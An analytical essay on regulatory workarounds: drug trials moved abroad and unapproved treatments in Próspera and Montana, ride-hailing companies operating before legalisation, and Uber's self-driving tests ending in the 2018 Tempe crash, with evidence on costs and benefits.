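These times start at different points, so they are not directly comparable. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) reports a closer comparison by Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner. He put the average time from the first request for advice to permission to begin at 380 days in the United States and 220 in China. China's shortened formal review cannot explain the gap, because it still takes 30 working days, or about six weeks, compared with 30 calendar days in the United States. The Reagan-Udall Foundation attributes China's speed to its many contract research firms, its trained staff and a regulator that grew from 200 reviewers in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024.

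### How much testing has moved

Chinese companies' share of trials started worldwide rose from 1% in 2009 to 32% in 2025, when American companies started 35%. Sources differ on when China passed the United States in total registered trials. HHS reports that this happened in 2024, when China had more than 7,100, or 39% of the world's total. BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge* cites research that dates it to 2020.

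Most of this growth comes from Chinese companies testing their drugs at home, which is not regulatory arbitrage. In 2025 Chinese companies sponsored 77% of the trials begun in China, and American companies sponsored 11%. Australia is a better example of regulatory arbitrage. The number of Phase 1 cancer trials started there rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022, and small North American companies sponsored most of them.

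American companies can also benefit from lighter rules abroad without moving a trial, by buying rights to a drug that someone else has already tested there. The buyer gets human data that would have taken longer to produce in the United States. HHS values global companies' licensing of Chinese drugs in 2025 at more than $137 billion.

### When the FDA accepts foreign results

The FDA can accept a foreign trial conducted without an investigational new drug application (IND), but the trial must follow good clinical practice, an international standard for running trials and recording their results. According to FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), the legal conditions include independent ethical review, informed consent and the agency's ability to inspect the site and check its records. If an application to sell a drug relies only on foreign data, the results must also apply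 to American patients and medical practice.

A drug can fail that last condition even if the foreign trial was sound. AgencyIQ's *External groups seek to chart course for global oncology trials* (2025) notes that the American population is more ethnically mixed than many others and that standard care differs between countries. A new drug may look good against a treatment that American doctors no longer use. Testing Tyvyt only in China saved time at the start, but in 2022, as Clinical Trials Arena reports, the FDA refused to approve it for a common form of lung cancer, although China had approved it for the same use. The agency recommended another trial covering several regions, and Eli Lilly, which held the American rights, gave up the drug outside China.

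The FDA has found foreign trials harder to check than domestic ones. In 2010 the HHS Inspector General reported that 80% of applications to sell drugs contained foreign data and that more than half of trial sites were abroad. In 2008 the FDA had inspected 1.9% of domestic sites and 0.7% of foreign ones. The agency later expanded its work abroad, but the Government Accountability Office counted only 46 inspections of clinical trial sites in China between fiscal year 2012 and March 2023, about four a year. Low inspection rates do not show that the data were bad, but they do mean that for most sites an FDA inspection was only a possibility.

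In 2026 journalists reported the deaths of three patients, two of them children, in separate investigator-initiated gene-editing trials in China. Two members of Congress complained to the FDA that researchers in one case had concealed a child's death and published results that left it out. In another case, they wrote, the FDA had reportedly cleared the treatment for American trials before the company made the death public. The FDA may have known more than the public did, so this does not prove that it was deceived, but doctors and patients elsewhere cannot learn about a treatment's risks from a death that is kept hidden.

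When researchers do share their results, the benefit can be large. In 2017 doctors in China reported that 33 of the first 35 patients given an experimental treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had gone into remission. The treatment reprograms patients' own immune cells. Johnson & Johnson bought a share of it that December, American trials followed, and the FDA approved it as Carvykti in 2022. The Chinese trial had no control group, but a later randomised trial confirmed the benefit. American patients gained from China's lighter rules, and the treatment still went through FDA review before it was sold to them.

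### America's response

American officials have tried both to discourage testing abroad and to make testing at home faster. In June 2025 the FDA said it was halting new trials that would send Americans' living cells to be genetically engineered in China and other countries it considered hostile. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed barring the FDA from considering Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean trial data in support of an investigational new drug (IND) application, according to Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data* (2026). In a September statement that named no countries, FDA officials promised more inspectors and more public information about their findings, and warned companies against relying on sites that the agency cannot inspect.

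The drug industry has resisted penalties for running early trials abroad. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) describes negotiations over a $10 million charge for companies that first tested a drug in people outside the United States. The negotiators replaced the charge with a $2 million fee reduction for companies that ran those first tests in the country. A later proposal, described in HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*, would halve the application fee if at least one Phase 1 trial had taken place in the United States.

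The FDA is also borrowing part of the Australian model. In a pilot programme, research hospitals and other outside institutions will help companies prepare an IND and review its parts. The FDA will examine the material as it arrives and make the final decision. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reports that the pilot formally began on 15 September. BioCentury expects the first submissions in 2027 (*FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot*, 2026). The agency has separately asked Congress for an optional faster pathway for trials with enough existing evidence. The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off* reports that House appropriators want a pilot in which ethics committees review lower-risk trials.

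The Federal Reserve made a similar choice in 1981, when it let New York banks do offshore business at home. The case for relaxing the rule is stronger here, because much of the lost time was spent on data that nobody needed. Discouraging foreign trials could also do harm. Participants at the Reagan-Udall meeting pointed out that early foreign results can reveal dangers before any American takes the drug. They preferred accepting reliable, relevant foreign data by default and refusing it for specific scientific reasons. They had an interest in keeping foreign testing cheap, but their point about safety holds if the foreign researchers report what went wrong.

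### Patients who travel

Some companies have also avoided the need for sales approval by bringing patients to the treatment. In 2016 Rational Vaccines, co-founded by the American microbiologist William Halford, tested a live herpes vaccine on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Kaiser Health News reported in 2017 that most of the 20 participants were Americans with herpes whom the company had flown in for repeated injections. Neither the FDA nor an institutional review board oversaw the trial, and the government of St Kitts and Nevis said nobody had told it about the work. Peter Thiel and others later invested in the company. Halford had earlier injected patients in Illinois hotel rooms without permission, which was evasion rather than regulatory arbitrage.

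Halford, who died in June 2017, said the vaccine had helped. Some participants reported side effects, and several sued the company. The FDA had opened a criminal investigation by 2018. The trial could not settle whether the vaccine worked, because it had no placebo group. Someone who averages six herpes outbreaks a year might volunteer after a bad year with ten. The next year would probably be closer to six, a fall of about 40%, even if the vaccine did nothing. A placebo group would show the same fall, so researchers could subtract it.

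Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, offers a more permanent arrangement. Businesses there can choose rules from a list of foreign countries or propose their own, and they must carry liability insurance, so liability after the fact replaces prior approval. The American company Minicircle has used the zone to offer, for about $25,000, a gene therapy that makes the body produce more follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The company reported that recipients gained muscle and lost fat, but it compared them only with their own earlier measurements. People who pay for such a treatment may also start exercising, which could produce the same changes. The group was also too small, and followed too briefly, to reveal a rare or slow harm, such as a cancer that appears years later.

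In 2022, Honduras repealed the law that allowed special economic zones such as Próspera, and in 2024 its Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. Próspera kept operating and brought an arbitration claim for almost $11 billion against the country. A small country that agrees to host an experiment may therefore find it expensive to reverse that decision.

Montana has brought the idea into the United States. A law signed in May 2025 lets the state license clinics to offer treatments that have passed Phase 1 but lack FDA approval. Patients must give informed consent, but they do not have to be terminally ill, as most earlier "right to try" laws required. Clinics must spend 2% of their net profits on access for Montana residents. Federal law still restricts shipping unapproved drugs across state lines, so a clinic also needs a supplier willing to take the legal risk.

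Passing Phase 1 is weak evidence that a drug works. In figures for 2014 to 2021 reproduced by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, 31% of drugs in Phase 2 went on to Phase 3, and 58% of those in Phase 3 reached an application. At those rates, about 18% of drugs that enter Phase 2 reach an application. Some of the others are dropped for commercial reasons, but many don't work well enough or prove unsafe. Phase 1 trials are also too small to detect rare side effects reliably. A trial of 50 people has about a 90% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 500 (0.998^50 ≈ 0.90).

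Montana's clinics could still help some patients, especially those who would die before a trial finished. But a clinic that charges for a treatment has little reason to give half its customers a placebo, and patients who get sick after flying home may never appear in its records.

### The drug lag

The best argument for these workarounds is that people also die waiting for drugs to be approved. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the earlier trend to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 drug amendments, and found that fewer than half that many appeared. He saw little sign that the drugs still being introduced were better. He concluded that the law harmed consumers, on balance, about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines.

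Critics replied that drug discovery had become harder everywhere. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. Research productivity fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. This supports part of Peltzman's claim, though his estimate of the cost depends on how well early sales measure a drug's value to patients.

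The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the dates on which drugs became available in Britain and the United States, and called the American delay the "drug lag". He estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. In the mid-1970s, however, British doctors discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Later trials showed that other drugs of the same type did prevent deaths after heart attacks. Wardell was right that Americans were missing a valuable kind of medicine, but the delay also protected them from practolol's side effects.

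The evidence is better on what happened when the FDA sped up its reviews. From 1992 companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Together the studies favour hiring more reviewers over tightening deadlines. They do not support skipping the review, because companies still had to show that their drugs worked.

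The original drug lag has mostly disappeared. HHS reports that over half of new drugs now launch first in the United States. American patients now lose less time waiting for final approval, and a relatively larger share of the delay comes before the first human test, a stage that Australia and China reach faster. This makes early testing abroad easier to defend than selling unproven treatments in Próspera.

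### What moving saved

By Makary's averages, a company that starts in China instead of the United States saves about five months before its first trial. Starting in Australia may save as much time or more, because the start-up process is short and avoids both the FDA's review and much of the preparation for it. Moving trials abroad makes research cheaper and produces results earlier, but the known harms include deaths in Chinese trials that became public late. Injury rates among participants are much less clear than start-up times.

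American regulators took about 14 years to respond to the Australian route, counting from 2012, when there were still few cancer trials in Australia, to the 2026 pilot. They never closed the route and may end up copying it. Companies therefore still need permission to test drugs in the United States, but that requirement is becoming lighter. They also still need full approval to sell a drug, and a company that saves five months at the start has years of trials ahead, during which someone may notice a danger.

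Patients who travelled to St Kitts or Próspera avoided the years of waiting for approval, but nobody can say with confidence whether this helped or harmed them. The FDA was investigating the St Kitts trial within about two years. Honduras turned against Próspera in about the same time but failed to stop it. Montana's legislature accepted the workaround, but the federal approval requirement stayed in place. So far, few people have used these routes, mainly those who can afford the trip and the treatment, and no company has used them to supply the whole American market.

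## Ride-hailing companies that entered cities before permission

Ride-hailing companies served a large market without prior approval. Uber and Lyft could not move their rides abroad as a drug company can move a trial. They began carrying passengers where the rules appeared to forbid it and asked for new rules once they had customers.

### What a taxi licence controlled

Large American cities have capped the number of taxis since the Great Depression, usually by requiring a permit, called a medallion, for each cab. Cities also set fares, check drivers' records and require commercial insurance. Fixed fares and compulsory insurance protect passengers who hail a cab in the street and cannot compare prices or ask about insurance. The cap mainly protected existing operators from new competitors.

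In San Francisco the cap also produced a long wait for medallions. Voters decided in 1978 that only working drivers could hold medallions and that nobody could sell them, so drivers kept them as long as possible. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco* (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016) puts the wait for a new applicant at 12 to 15 years. Unlike drug trials, which also take years, the wait produced no evidence.

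Passengers also waited for taxis. In a 2001 test, 588 telephone calls for a taxi brought 237 cabs. The city later issued more medallions, but in 2012 only 56% of residents who took taxis on weekdays said that a taxi usually came within 15 minutes.

Limousines had easier rules. A state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), gave a permit to any company that met its safety and insurance requirements, and it did not limit the number of limousines or their fares. Passengers had to book in advance, but the rules did not specify how far in advance.

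### California from 2010 to 2013

UberCab opened in San Francisco in July 2010 with ten drivers. Its app summoned licensed limousines, a fairly ordinary use of the choice between regulatory categories. The ride resembled a taxi ride, but in legal terms the passenger had booked a limousine a few minutes ahead. On 19 October the city's transport agency ordered the company to stop, arguing that its name showed it to be a taxi company. A day later the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also ordered it to stop, because it was acting as a carrier without a permit. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Flores Dewey and Rayle found no evidence that the CPUC tried to enforce its order, and by February 2011 Uber had raised another $11 million.

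In 2012 two other start-ups, Sidecar and Lyft, went much further and let people with no taxi or limousine licence carry passengers in their own cars. Sidecar began testing in February and had provided more than 10,000 trips by June. Lyft released its app to the public in August. Both companies had studied the rules and talked to regulators. They had concluded that the taxi and limousine rules could not accommodate people who drove a few hours a week, and neither company applied for a permit.

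The companies relied on a state exemption for carpools, which covered work-related trips that were incidental to the driver's own journey and not mainly for profit. To qualify, they asked passengers for "donations" instead of fares. Sidecar made passengers enter a destination so that drivers could, in theory, pick someone going their way. Lyft stated in its terms of service that it did not provide transportation.

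Uber asked the CPUC to shut Lyft down, and in July 2012 Uber introduced its own cheaper service, UberX. The CPUC's enforcement staff ordered Lyft and Sidecar to stop on 23 August, but both kept operating. On 14 November the CPUC (2012) announced citations of $20,000 each against Lyft, Sidecar and Uber for operating illegally. Uber (2012) replied that every transport provider it worked with in California had a licence.

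The companies now tried to change the rules. They hired former officials to lobby for them, and more than 6,000 people signed a petition that a Sidecar investor had started. In December the CPUC began work on new regulations. In January 2013 it suspended its orders and cancelled the fines in return for proof of insurance and checks on drivers. That April Uber announced that it would treat 30 days without enforcement against a competitor as tacit approval to offer the same service. It later took a similar approach to testing self-driving cars. Uber claimed in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* that it had served hundreds of thousands of people in California in the five months after its agreement with the CPUC, before any permanent rule existed.

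Flores Dewey and Rayle attribute much of the outcome to two officials. Mayor Ed Lee, who wanted San Francisco to attract technology companies, kept the city's transport agency from claiming authority over the new services. That left the decision to the CPUC, which had no history with the taxi industry. The CPUC's president, Michael Peevey, then took the matter away from the enforcement staff. Companies usually shop for jurisdictions to get a friendlier regulator, and the ride-hailing companies got one without moving.

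The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) unanimously adopted its rules for ride-hailing companies on 19 September 2013. Uber had argued that it was only a software provider, protected by federal and state laws that limit the regulation of internet services. It pointed out that Google had not become an electric utility by offering an app that displayed a household's power use. The commissioners answered in *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) that Uber did the work of a limousine dispatcher, and that Google, unlike Uber, had not collected its users' payments for the service and kept a share. They also counted riders' donations as payment. In 1965 the CPUC had treated even free rides to a skating arena as paid transport, because the rides brought the owner customers.

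The companies lost the legal argument but got most of what they wanted. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) created a new category, the transportation network company, for businesses that use an app to connect passengers with drivers in their own cars. The company needs a permit, but its individual drivers do not. It may set its own fares and add any number of drivers. In return, it must check drivers' criminal and driving records, train them, make sure their cars pass a 19-point inspection, and carry at least $1 million in liability insurance per incident.

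San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected in its *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* (2013) that the CPUC should not leave the enforcement of critical safety rules to the companies. This worry was reasonable, since Uber withheld much of the trip data that the new rules required, and in January 2016 the CPUC held an Uber subsidiary in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 decision. Ten years later, the CPUC's *Resolution TEB-001* (2026) was still dealing with Uber's past compliance with the inspection rule.

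### How the category spread

Colorado passed the first state law on ride-hailing companies in June 2014. The state's regulator had maintained that Lyft and UberX were operating there illegally, CBS News reported. Flores Dewey and Rayle counted 22 states with similar rules by July 2015. Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation* counted 48 states and the District of Columbia by June 2017. According to *State TNC Statutes and Regulations*, only Oregon and Vermont lacked such a law at the end of 2017, although a few states, such as Maine and Minnesota, regulated little more than insurance.

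Many of these laws also took power from cities. Mobility Lab reports that 33 states had explicitly overridden local rules by August 2017. Taxi owners often had influence in city halls but little in state capitals, so the ride-hailing companies gained by moving the decision to the states. Austin tried to require fingerprint checks for drivers, and its voters supported the checks in May 2016. Uber and Lyft left the city within days. A year later Texas legislators cancelled all local rules on ride-hailing, including those of 20 cities, and both companies came back. The R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank, describes many of the state laws as hasty compromises to accommodate a popular service of doubtful legality.

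### Changing the law as a business plan

Pollman and Barry (2017) named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, defining a regulatory entrepreneur as a company for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Established companies have long lobbied to protect businesses that were already legal, whereas Uber entered a business whose legality was doubtful and needed the law to change to survive.

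In a 2016 manuscript of the article, the two law professors write that such companies start operating in a legal grey area, or break the law, and seek forgiveness later. They grow as fast as they can, if necessary by selling below cost, so that banning them becomes politically difficult. Then they ask users to pressure officials. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on ride-hailing cars in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed a 25-minute wait and directed users to a petition. City hall received over 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

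Pollman and Barry distinguish this from regulatory arbitrage. Uber's original limousine service was arbitrage, and it was arguably lawful. Lyft and Sidecar attempted arbitrage with their donations, but the arrangement fitted the carpool exemption so badly that neither the city's regulators nor the CPUC's staff accepted it. After that, the companies ignored orders to obey the law and bet that officials would give up first, rather than using a gap in the law.

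Two later disclosures support this reading. In March 2017 *The New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a program called Greyball to identify officials in Portland and elsewhere and keep them from getting rides. A company confident that its service was legal would have had less reason to hide it from inspectors. Uber said the program also protected drivers from other threats, and promised to stop using it against regulators. In July 2022 *The Guardian* and other newspapers published the Uber Files, more than 124,000 leaked documents from 2013 to 2017. In some messages, executives acknowledged that the service was illegal in places where it operated. Uber responded that it had changed under new management.

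*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) takes a more favourable view, arguing that such companies create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. San Francisco's experience partly supports this. The city had studied its taxi shortage for more than a decade without fixing it, and passengers could show their preference only once an alternative existed. However, a petition in an app reaches the people who benefit from the service but misses pedestrians, bus passengers stuck in traffic and people without smartphones, who have as much claim to be heard.

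### Where approval held

Other governments were less accommodating. In 2014 a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber over UberPop, the European version of its service with unlicensed drivers, and that December a Spanish judge ordered it to stop. The association's case, usually called *Elite Taxi*, went to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Uber again presented itself as a technology company. That label helped it even more in Europe than in California, because EU law forbids member states to require prior authorisation merely because a business provides an online service, but leaves them free to license transport.

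On 20 December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Uber's app was an inseparable part of a transport service, because drivers would not have offered rides without it and because Uber set at least the maximum fare, collected the money and exercised some control over the quality of cars and drivers. Two years later the same court accepted that Airbnb was an online service, partly because it did not set rents and hosts had other ways to find guests. The companies' control over price and supply decided how the court classified them. In California, Uber's share of the fare had played a similar role. The European ruling on Uber left countries free to require licences. California's decision led to a category designed for the companies.

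Transport for London had licensed Uber as a private hire operator since 2012, so it could refuse to renew the licence. It did so in September 2017, citing how Uber reported serious crimes and obtained background checks, and how it had explained its use of Greyball. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a magistrate granted it a 15-month licence after it had changed its management and procedures. In November 2019 the agency refused again after finding that unauthorised drivers had used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips. Uber again kept operating, fixed the problem and won an 18-month licence in 2020. Each time, the threat of losing a large market led Uber to make corrections within about a year.

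Some countries got Uber to leave or to suspend a service. It suspended UberPop in France in 2015 after police detained two of its executives. It left Hungary in 2016, when a new law allowed the authorities to block illegal booking apps, and Denmark in 2017, when a law required taxi meters and seat sensors. It returned to Hungary in 2024 and to Denmark in 2025 by working with licensed taxi companies. Both countries upheld their approval requirements, but passengers there went without Uber for most of a decade.

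### What riders gained and what other people lost

How much that loss matters depends on what the service was worth. Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, studied almost 50 million occasions in 2015 when people in four American cities opened the app and saw a price for UberX. At busy times Uber multiplied its fares by a number that its software calculated and then rounded to one decimal place. Customers saw a multiplier of 1.2 if the software calculated 1.249, but 1.3 if it calculated 1.251. Conditions were practically the same in both cases, so a difference in how many people booked showed the effect of price alone.

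The economists used many such comparisons to estimate how much more riders would have paid. Each dollar spent on UberX gave riders about $1.60 in consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. On average, a person who paid $10 would have paid up to $26. The economists estimated the national surplus at $6.8 billion for 2015. The rounding makes this a strong design for measuring how riders respond to prices. Its main weakness is that it measures what riders would lose if UberX suddenly vanished. With more time, some riders would buy cars or taxi companies would expand, so the lasting gain is probably smaller. One of the economists worked for Uber, which supplied the data.

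The figure also leaves out effects on people who were not in the car. Erhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, compared traffic in San Francisco in 2010, when ride-hailing hardly existed, with traffic in 2016. Weekday vehicle delay rose by 62%, compared with the 22% that a model of the city's travel predicted from job growth, population growth and road changes alone. If the model is right, ride-hailing caused about two-thirds of the increase.

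That result depends on how well the model describes a hypothetical city without ride-hailing. Tarduno (2021), in *The Congestion Costs of Uber and Lyft*, instead studied what happened to traffic when the two companies suddenly left Austin in 2016. He estimated that they had slowed daytime traffic there by about 2.3%, at a cost of $33 million to $52 million a year, roughly as much as riders in the city gained. Smaller ride-hailing companies took over some of the trips, so this may understate the effect. Austin is also less dense than San Francisco, so both studies may be right about their own city. Both found that ride-hailing made traffic worse, contrary to Lyft's early claim that it would fill empty seats and take cars off the road.

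Evidence on traffic deaths is less consistent. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi compared the change in deaths after ride-hailing launched in American cities with the change in cities that didn't yet have it. They found an increase of about 3%, among pedestrians as well as people in vehicles. About 37,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so an effect of that size nationwide would mean about 1,100 more deaths annually.

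Anderson and Davis (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*. Using Uber's figures for monthly trips in each neighbourhood, they estimated that the service reduced alcohol-related deaths by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%. The effect was concentrated at night and on weekends, which is consistent with drinkers leaving their cars at home. When they used launch dates instead of trip numbers, the results were inconsistent and statistically insignificant. Launch dates are a poor measure because they don't distinguish a city with a few hundred rides a month from one with a million. This is a good reason to doubt the 3% increase, but trips were not randomly distributed either, so the safest conclusion is that even the direction of the effect is unsettled.

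### What could still be corrected

Some harms were easy to correct after the service had grown. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver in San Francisco killed a six-year-old girl. He had the app open but no passenger, and the insurance that the CPUC had required three months earlier did not cover the accident. California's legislature closed this gap in September 2014. The remedy was clear and did not threaten low fares or short waits, so the companies had little reason to rally their users against it.

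Congestion was harder to address because fewer cars meant longer waits. New York froze the number of for-hire vehicles in August 2018, three years after Uber defeated the mayor's first proposal. By then the city had more than 100,000, up from about 63,000 in 2015. The freeze prevented further growth but did not reverse the earlier increase, since taking licences away from tens of thousands of drivers would have been much harder than never issuing them.

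The companies most strongly resisted attempts to change their drivers' employment status. In 2019 California passed a law that would have made many ride-hailing drivers employees, entitled to a minimum wage and sick pay. Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent more than $200 million on a ballot measure to keep drivers as contractors, and voters approved it in November 2020. The measure gave drivers some benefits, such as guaranteed minimum earnings for time spent on trips, but fewer than the law would have given them.

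Stricter passenger safety rules came late even in Colorado, the first state to pass a law on ride-hailing companies. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill to require regular criminal record checks and reviews of drivers after complaints. Uber threatened to leave the state, and the governor, Jared Polis, vetoed the bill. He signed a revised version the next year, according to Denver7's *Sponsors of new law say Colorado has strongest safety regulations for rideshares* (2026). The law requires a new check every six months for about 35,000 drivers, and annual data on safety incidents. Colorado thus began to collect such data systematically 12 years after legalising ride-hailing. In its first safety report, Uber counted 3,045 sexual assaults in the United States in 2018, about one for every 430,000 trips. No comparable national count exists for taxis, so nobody can say whether they were safer.

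People who had obeyed the old rules also lost money. San Francisco had started selling some medallions to drivers in August 2010, a month after UberCab opened, and took in $16 million for 60 new ones. Between 2012 and 2014, the average number of monthly trips per taxi fell from 1,424 to 504. New York later helped its medallion owners reduce their debts, but by then drivers had spent years repaying loans on permits that had lost most of their value.

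### A permit without the queue

For drivers in San Francisco, ride-hailing replaced a wait of 12 to 15 years for a medallion with a much shorter sign-up. Bypassing the queue removed little time for finding and correcting problems, because nobody had been using the wait to look for dangers. The loss came from skipping the checks on insurance and drivers, which a regulator could have completed in months. A limited trial with compulsory insurance and trip data might have kept most of the riders' gains and revealed the insurance gap before the service spread.

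California's rules took 19 months to catch up with ride-hailing, from Sidecar's first test in February 2012 to the decision of September 2013. Most other states accepted the service within the next four years. European courts and governments acted about as quickly, but often to enforce existing licensing rules. California still required approval for ride-hailing, but in a lighter form. A taxi driver still needs the city's permission to pick up passengers in the street, while a ride-hailing driver only has to pass the checks of a company that holds a state permit.

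## Self-driving cars: from California to Arizona and Texas

Uber took the same approach to testing self-driving cars, starting first and arguing afterwards about whether it needed permission. This time the regulator stopped the tests within a week, and Uber moved the cars to a state that required no permission.

### From San Francisco to Tempe

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that steered and braked by themselves while an employee sat behind the wheel. California had required a permit for such tests since 2014. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop the same day until it had a permit, according to Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

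Uber kept going and relied on category choice, arguing that its cars were not autonomous under California law. The statute defined autonomous technology as technology that could drive a car without a human controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars still needed an employee to watch the road. MacRumors (2016) reported that Uber also complained of unequal treatment, saying its cars could do no more than a Tesla using Autopilot. But every prototype needs watching, so on Uber's reading the permit for testing with a driver would have applied to almost nobody. Twenty other companies already testing in the state had applied for that permit.

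On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars because the company had not marked them as test vehicles, and Uber took them off the road. KQED reported that Uber had warned earlier that it might go to places with friendlier rules. On 22 December it loaded the cars onto a truck for Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly invited the company.

Uber had hardly any delay to avoid. The permit cost $150, and The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet* put the wait for it at 72 hours. By leaving, Uber mainly avoided the conditions that came with the permit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later described both states' rules in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). For tests with a person in the car,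 they differed as follows:

| | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Reviewed by the DMV | None |
| Person in charge | Specially trained, and either driving or actively monitoring | Someone, inside or outside the car, to direct it if necessary |
| Earlier testing | Required, under controlled conditions | No requirement |
| Reports to the state | Every crash, and a yearly count of the times the system disengaged | None |
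| Paying passengers | Forbidden | No special rule |

Arizona's governor had also set up an oversight committee in 2015, which met twice. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, neither the committee nor the state's transport and police departments collected any safety information from the companies.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

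By early 2018 Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March, one of them was driving itself at 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, began pushing her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a cyclist. When the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to step in. They had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency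 braking during tests, because its radar interfered with Uber's.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that if she had been watching, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. She had completed the same route 73 times. People are poor at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and investigators call the resulting loss of attention "automation complacency."

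Uber had made this more dangerous the previous autumn by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber's cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

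The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Whether a permit would have prevented it

Requiring a permit like California's in Arizona probably would not have saved Herzberg, although the last of those findings suggests that it might have. California gave Uber a permit in March 2017, a year before the crash, and the company resumed testing in San Francisco.

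The permit's conditions might not have corrected what went wrong in Tempe. California required a trained operator who paid attention, but Uber already gave its operators three weeks of training and banned them from using phones. It did not enforce the ban. California did not require a second operator or test whether the software could recognise a pedestrian. The yearly count of disengagements was also a weak check. The NTSB cites criticism that the count may encourage companies to make their systems hand over control less readily. It also notes that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules made testing safer.

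A permit could still have helped indirectly. An official might have asked why Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, or how it would notice if an operator stopped paying attention. Having to report crashes might also have given the company more reason to prevent them. But nothing in the investigation shows that California's reviewers asked Uber such questions in 2017.

Pennsylvania's later guidance addressed the problem more directly. From July 2018 it expected a company testing above 25 mph to put two people in the front of the car or give a single operator enhanced training. It also required a plan for dealing with inattention. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies that applied had to supply more information before the state approved them. Under such a rule, Uber would at least have had to explain its move to one operator on a 45 mph road. But regulators learned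 what to ask from the Tempe crash that killed Herzberg. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced their guidance, whereas California had written its rules before any such crash.

Legal liability did little to make up for the lack of prior oversight. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The investigation probably changed Uber's conduct more. When the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph, and cameras that sounded an alarm when the operator looked away. In a simulation of the crash, its updated software braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact.

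### Withdrawing permission

An approval regime also gives officials a permit they can withdraw. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, which shows that a state can stop a company it never approved, but Uber had already halted its tests by then. California's suspension of Cruise in 2023 was a harder test of a state's power to stop a company, because Cruise wanted to continue.

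On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

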